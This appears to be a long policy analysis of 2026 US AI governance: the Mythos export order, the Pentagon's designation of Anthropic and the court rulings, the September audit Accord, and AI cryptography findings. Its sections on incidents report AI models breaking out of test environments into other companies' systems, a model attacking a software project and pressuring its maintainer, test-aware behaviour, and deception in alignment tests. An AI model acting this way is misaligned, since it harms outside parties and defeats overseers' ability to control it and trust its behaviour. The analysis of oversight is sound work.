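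Because of the secrecy, other developers had to work out from leaks what might get a model shut down. An official told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but did not define that level. The mere existence of a jailbreak can't be the standard either, because the government could then withdraw any model it liked. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic made the standard even harder to work out. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the order was unrelated to the quarrel, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed it as proof that he had been right to exclude the company.

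When the government partly lifted the order, it chose which organisations could use Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was under similar limits, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

A company could also use this process against a competitor. War on the Rocks published an argument that even sound evidence needs a structured process, so that officials do not simply take one company's word over another's. That is a little unfair to the White House, which did consult the NSA. But Anthropic could not challenge a finding it had not seen, and outsiders don't know which five or more other companies called or what they reported, so they can't judge those companies' motives. Amazon at least told Anthropic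 about the jailbreak, but a less scrupulous competitor could have gone straight to Bessent.

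## The Department of Defense and the supply-chain risk designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to shut Anthropic out of government work more than three months before the Commerce Department restricted its models. That dispute also began with a risk claim, though an unusual one, when Anthropic told the Department of Defense that its own product was not safe for two things the department might want to do with it. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Because Anthropic sued, much of the evidence behind the designation is public, unlike the evidence for the Commerce Department's June export order.

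### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and relations with Anthropic were good until late 2025, according to the undisputed history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

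In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible. The technical claims relied on Anthropic's own training and testing, and Lin's order mentions no independent test of Claude in either role. But the department does not seem to have disputed those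 claims, and Hegseth called the concerns "understandable".

The disagreement was mostly about who decides how the military can use Anthropic's models. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have barely restricted it. Officials had a reasonable worry about how the limits would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. A commander can't wait for a company's approval in the middle of an operation. The usual remedy is to buy from another supplier, and Amodei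 repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

### The directives of 27 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

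At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with up to six months for agencies such as the Department of Defense to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have prevented these companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

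Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended Claude the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked it. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". On 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending its use of Anthropic's products. Five weeks later he warned banks about what an Anthropic model could do. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued final orders to stop using the company's products, while five others had taken only interim steps. In the messages she quotes, no agency mentions finding a flaw in Claude.

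### How the department built its finding

The department wrote its analysis after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael completed a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after the directives, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive the determination in that case until 19 March, ten days after it sued. The only supporting document that predated the directives was a contractor's report of 26 February, and Lin found that it gave no evidence of the supposed risks.

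Michael argued mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, leaving the department running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He was wrong about how the technology works. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read what the military types into it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Michael's memo did not explain how a remote shutdown would happen, and a single question to Anthropic would probably have cleared up the mistake.

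Michael repeated the claim to the court on 17 March. A week later he submitted a second declaration that dealt only with the risk from new versions, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Their remaining theory was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model. Anthropic could do this, but so could other suppliers, and the department controls when it installs a new version. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

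The remaining issue was trust. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role in operations and became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and finally when its leadership questioned the military's use of Claude during active operations. The evidence for the last claim, which sounds the most serious, is thin. It rests on a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software supplier, and the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the morality of the operation. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection.

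The department also skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one, but he was responsible for research and engineering, and he was negotiating the contract at the same time. He said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulations. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters to committees. The letters named no milder measures, although ending the contract was an obvious option.

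On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email strongly suggests that he did not consider Anthropic a likely saboteur at the time.

Lin saw a similar contradiction in the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Anthropic could be both essential and a supply-chain risk, since a customer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But Hegseth was proposing to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, which would have made little sense if he had feared that the company would sabotage its software.

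### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. The laws' definitions of supply-chain risk differ by a few words. The first definition comes from Lin's order, and the second comes from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's critical account of the second ruling, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
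|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | A person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
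| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In the California case, Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and she reasoned that being stubborn about contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. Even with the deference courts owe the government on national security, she found no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage.

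Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same regardless of the speech. Lin thought the government's own words were decisive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited the company's conduct in the press in his memo as a reason for the higher risk. The same two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

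She also pointed out that the directives came one day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei published anything about it. However, Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the memo is good evidence of motive regardless of the timing.

Anthropic won on due process as well, because it had no chance to answer the allegations before the government acted on them. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Lin called the broad measures "illegal and baseless", but left the department free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI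 Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses, and that Lin had given this too little weight.

In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas, both Trump appointees, formed the majority.

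Katsas's opinion interpreted "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", which the company quoted in its later petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department therefore did not need to show malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. The majority also cited the executive's question about an overseas mission and tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem with refusals. The majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for its finding, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

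Katsas worried in particular about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is a better argument than Michael's theory of a hostile company controlling the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a refusal in combat could get people killed. But a contract term can't make Claude stop working, and the department can test a model for refusals. Any other supplier whose model sometimes refuses would pose the same danger, so the danger does not explain why Anthropic deserved a special label.

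On free speech, the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm. It concluded that Hegseth acted because the negotiations had failed. That is hard to accept because the department's own memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among its reasons. The majority could more plausibly have held that Hegseth would have designated the company anyway once the talks collapsed.

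The majority excused the lack of notice because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It added that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had not changed Hegseth's mind. That is a poor defence of the process, because the designation stayed in place even after Michael dropped his main technical claim in March.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a danger the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News report. Like Lin, she distinguished a supplier that deceives its customer from one that says in advance what it will not do.

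The statutes' different wording explains only part of the split between the courts. "Manipulate" is arguably broader than "subvert", and "adversary" appears only in Section 3252, so each court could be right about its own statute. But the courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted, and one of them must be wrong, because he signed both designations over the same dispute and the First Amendment applies equally to each. Lin seems more convincing about his motive because she relied on what officials wrote at the time. The majority's reading of Section 4713 is easier to defend, but it has awkward consequences. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would become a security risk by threatening to cut off a government customer that had not paid its bills.

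### What remains in force

The Section 4713 designation still applies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. They may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products on government work, and remove the products if the department tells them to. Lin's ruling lifted the other designation, along with Trump's ban on use by civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business with the company. Many contractors had reacted to Hegseth's ban before lawyers clarified its limits. In the California case, the Justice Department said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

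On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will in this one. Since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. The government had also appealed against Lin's preliminary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

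*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. If that argument succeeds, other developers that want to sell to the government will have a reason to say less about the risks of their models.

### Using the models of an excluded supplier

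By mid-April, officials were looking for ways to use Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. After its early briefings on the model, the company gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

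NASA was free to do so because Lin had suspended Trump's ban on 26 March. The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain, because the agency belongs to the Department of Defense, where the Section 4713 designation was still in force. Officials could reasonably have accepted Mythos for finding software flaws while refusing to rely on Claude in a weapon system. But the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such sensitive work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The D.C. Circuit's majority dismissed the contradiction, saying the government's work with Anthropic was limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called that description seemingly counterfactual.

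The military also kept using Claude in combat. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that Claude was still Central Command's primary AI tool during the strikes on Iran in March. It ran inside Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, and helped assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The military had integrated it too deeply into classified systems to remove it quickly. Its continued use did not breach the ban, which allowed six months for the changeover. Yet the majority used the same war to justify the department's decision to act before Anthropic could respond. If Claude was safe enough to help identify targets, the department could probably have waited a week or two for Anthropic's reply.

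### A new supplier and faster adoption

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater". Government lawyers later cited that message as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but the press published it on 4 March, a day after Hegseth had signed the designation. The OpenAI deal weakens the argument that the department had no milder option. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and the department had its new agreement with OpenAI before Michael had finished his memo.

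On 4 June, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the department's decision on its request for reconsideration. The decision left the designation in place. The next day, the administration issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that directed faster adoption of AI. The designation works against that goal, because a military that wants to adopt AI quickly benefits from having several leading developers to choose from, and it had excluded one whose abilities Hegseth himself had called "exquisite".

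The department has become one of the government's main testers of AI. Under the order of 2 June, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The department also already tests each new version of Claude before using it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. It was therefore well placed to check Amodei's original claim that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but neither side appears to have published such a test.

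## The September accord on audits and board committees

In the spring, officials mostly reacted to claims about what people could do with a model. Over the summer, developers began to disclose what their models had done outside their instructions. By late September, the president was asking the industry to audit itself.

### Incidents, warnings and a shelved model

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least one other company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that the trouble began two months earlier and that an OpenAI team had noticed unexpected behaviour before the disclosure.

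Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Meta had disclosed one incident. In mid-September OpenAI identified six more and proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting such cases (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

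These disclosures are better evidence about conduct than most tests, because the systems were real and their owners had not agreed to take part. But the companies were reporting on themselves, and the main outside check was small. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face case. They had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

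AISI also had an incident in July, while testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer, though AISI says no harm resulted. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models did attack less often, but their output also mentioned being in a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

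Researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might threaten human survival. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called for slower AI development in a September essay, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge on 12 September.

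Two days later President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The summer's incidents could not prove that AI will destroy humanity, but someone can find extinction far-fetched and still accept that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A White House official told Curi that companies who thought the situation so dire had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

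OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The finding is fairly credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault that prevents a release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

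The next day The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Apparently, OpenAI's internal checks had failed in this case but worked in the other. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the Times story broke while Altman was speaking at a product event.

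### Four layers, and how a bank does it

Trump and six executives signed the Accord at the White House that same day, 70 days after OpenAI's July disclosure. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company appears as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX in different accounts. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

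The text fills one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
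- **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that finance and other regulated industries already use this arrangement, on the principle that managers should not be the only people judging their own controls.

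| Layer in the Accord | Nearest equivalent in a bank | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Limits on what a trader may do, with alerts when someone exceeds them | A model that reaches an outside system in a way staff anticipated | Behaviour that nobody thought to monitor |
| Internal team | Risk, compliance and internal audit departments | A broken monitor, or an alert that nobody followed up | Problems that its own managers prefer to leave alone |
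| External auditor | The accounting firm that audits the bank | Blind spots that everyone inside the company shares | Anything outside the agreed scope, or misbehaviour by a model that recognises a test |
| Board committee | The board's audit and risk committees | A known danger that executives have put off dealing with | Whatever nobody reports to it |

Banks normally keep internal audit separate from the departments whose work it checks. Under the Accord, one internal team both checks the controls and ensures that problems are fixed, so it could be judging its own work. A bank's outside auditor also works to published standards and must meet legal tests of independence. Even with these safeguards, a clean audit does not guarantee that a bank is safe. KPMG signed one for Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank failed in March 2023.

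The bigger difference is that banks have government supervisors, who can inspect them without an invitation and order changes. Amodei's essay cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The same is true of any auditor under the Accord, since the company being audited hires the auditor.

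Outside checks can also be dangerous. The July attack on a software project happened during a government institute's test, so auditors who run models themselves will need strict controls too, but the Accord covers only the companies' controls.

The Hugging Face case suggests roughly where the layers might help. An OpenAI team noticed something odd, so there was some monitoring. If The New York Times is right about the executives, the weak point was the link between the people who saw a danger and the people who could act on it. A sensible remedy is a strong internal team that can report directly to independent directors.

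OpenAI already had part of this remedy, because its nonprofit kept responsibility for overseeing safety under the October 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain calls the July incident the biggest test of that arrangement so far. If the warnings never reached the nonprofit's directors, a new committee could miss the next ones in the same way, and if they did, having a committee was not enough. In September the nonprofit added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and he seems a more useful addition than another director who knows little about AI.

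Independence is harder to achieve at a company with a controlling shareholder. Zuckerberg's shares carry most of the votes at Meta, so directors depend on him for their seats even when they want to delay one of its models.

### The task force and the December dates

The Accord had no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Crowell & Moring, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due around 1 February 2027.

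On 3 December the task force met the six companies to set dates, and also discussed recent findings in cryptography. Emil Michael, the Defense Department official who called Anthropic a potentially "hostile party" in March, is one of the task force's vice-chairs and helps oversee the agreement, which relies on Anthropic to police itself.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its independent board committee is to meet to review compliance.

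The promise about the board is weaker than the others. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House wording reproduced in CNA (2026). The dates are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to adopt the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date without a completed audit.

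### Who may audit, and who sees the result

The Accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors, a test of their independence or an audit method. It doesn't require anyone to publish a report, and it doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Mondaq considers these omissions understandable in a short voluntary document but also the Accord's main weakness. The companies being audited are supposed to meet regularly to write the standards, so they will decide what counts as passing.

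Before the Accord, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun discussing a similar arrangement, an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. A shared body would at least make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

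OpenAI offers the first real example of what an audit might involve. On 16 November it announced agreements with four outside organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
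- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

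Apollo's terms are the most informative about who gets to see the results. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. That is a decent compromise, since readers will at least know where the gaps are. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about.

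Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that earlier, in September, OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers often give software companies time for fixes too. Unless the delay is short, it is harder to justify when the fault is in a model that people are already using.

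The arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Auditors who can interview only staff selected by management will probably hear less about warnings that management ignored.

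OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. thezvi finds that plausible, and it probably is, because checking whether safeguards would detect a misbehaving model is close to what the Accord describes. A company can apparently satisfy the Accord while doing less than its chief executive promised 17 days before the signing. thezvi also argues that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which a bank audit would routinely check.

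Employees' willingness to talk matters as much as formal access. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator who depends on them will learn less.

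Auditors also need money and methods. Most specialist evaluators are small nonprofits, and CNBC quoted the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who would pay for their work. METR does not accept funding from frontier developers, which protects its independence but limits how many people it can send. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, admitted to lacking "good approaches" for overseeing many AI agents working together.

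### Why officials had distrusted evaluators

Until September, administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best placed to do this work. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* attributes this largely to the groups' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many of the movement's supporters worry that AI could cause human extinction and want to slow its development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

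A second complaint is that evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also moved to METR. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

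People worried about bias towards slowing AI would want evaluators with other views, while those worried about friendships would want rules on conflicts of interest, such as the disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's new protocols. The objection about bias is weaker when an evaluator publishes its methods and evidence, because others can check its findings regardless of its views. The concern about friendships is stronger, but few people outside this small field have the skills to evaluate AI models. Consultancies such as Booz Allen could make evaluations somewhat more independent, though Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance.

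The Accord left both complaints unresolved. It endorsed outside evaluators without specifying which ones were acceptable, and OpenAI went on to choose METR.

### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The document sets no penalties for a breach, and no federal agency is responsible for checking compliance. The only remaining sanction is embarrassment, which requires outsiders to find out about a breach, and the companies don't have to publish their audits.

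Other laws can still apply. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so a false claim to have met the commitments could mislead investors. California's suit against OpenAI did not rely on the Accord. The administration also has informal ways to punish a company, which it used against Anthropic in February and June, but using them over a broken promise would make the Accord much less voluntary than it looks.

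The Accord changed little for some signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, Eastland reported. OpenAI had also supported outside tests of early models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Those tests mostly measured what a model could do, whereas the Accord is about whether a company's controls work. Google had proposed an industry tester and let CAISI examine its models. Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company probably have to change the most under the Accord because they had put less emphasis on outside audits, so their choice of auditor by 31 December will be more informative than OpenAI's.

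The people at the signing disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and credited Trump. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time and that the companies will carry them out regardless.

### Three proposals in Congress

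By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the Accord's external assessment a legal basis and the backing of a regulator. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not make the Accord's internal controls federal requirements. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI was already backing the act in mid-September.

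Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than the Accord on external assessment, because it would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the Accord's four layers, only the company itself can approve a release. The June order on voluntary testing also left that decision to the developer.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is the closest of the three to bank supervision, and companies could not dismiss the evaluators as they can an auditor. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, which would indirectly support the Accord's internal controls and checking team by making them expensive to neglect. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, a power with no counterpart in the Accord.

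None of the three seems to address the independent board committee. The omission may be deliberate, since a regulator that can block a model depends less on directors to do it. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies could keep relying mainly on auditors they choose themselves until mid-2028.

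## The cryptography findings and the NSA's request to pause research

When officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, they also repeated their reassurance that recent encryption discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. In the earlier cases, companies had withheld models, but outsiders could still debate the test results. This time the companies withheld the discoveries, and the government has not published its analysis of them.

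### Why encryption depends on hard problems

Multiplying 101 by 113 takes a few seconds on paper. Working backward from the answer, 11,413, to those two numbers takes much longer, and the difference becomes enormous as the numbers grow. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this difference. Anyone can scramble a message using a number of about 600 digits, but only someone who knows that number's factors can unscramble it.

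Cryptographers believe that factoring large numbers is hard because capable people have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one, but nobody has proved it. The same is true of the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might prove such assumptions wrong.

A large enough quantum computer would solve both problems quickly. None exists yet, but to prepare for one, the US standards institute, NIST, finalised three standards in 2024 for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on other problems. Two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions and apparently very hard in 500.

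### What the complexity results imply

AI overturned several similar beliefs in complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. The best known was the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every condition in a long list holds. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October, as Fortnow (2026) described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation. Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) had refuted two other hypotheses by strengthening a proof from an Anthropic model. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero.

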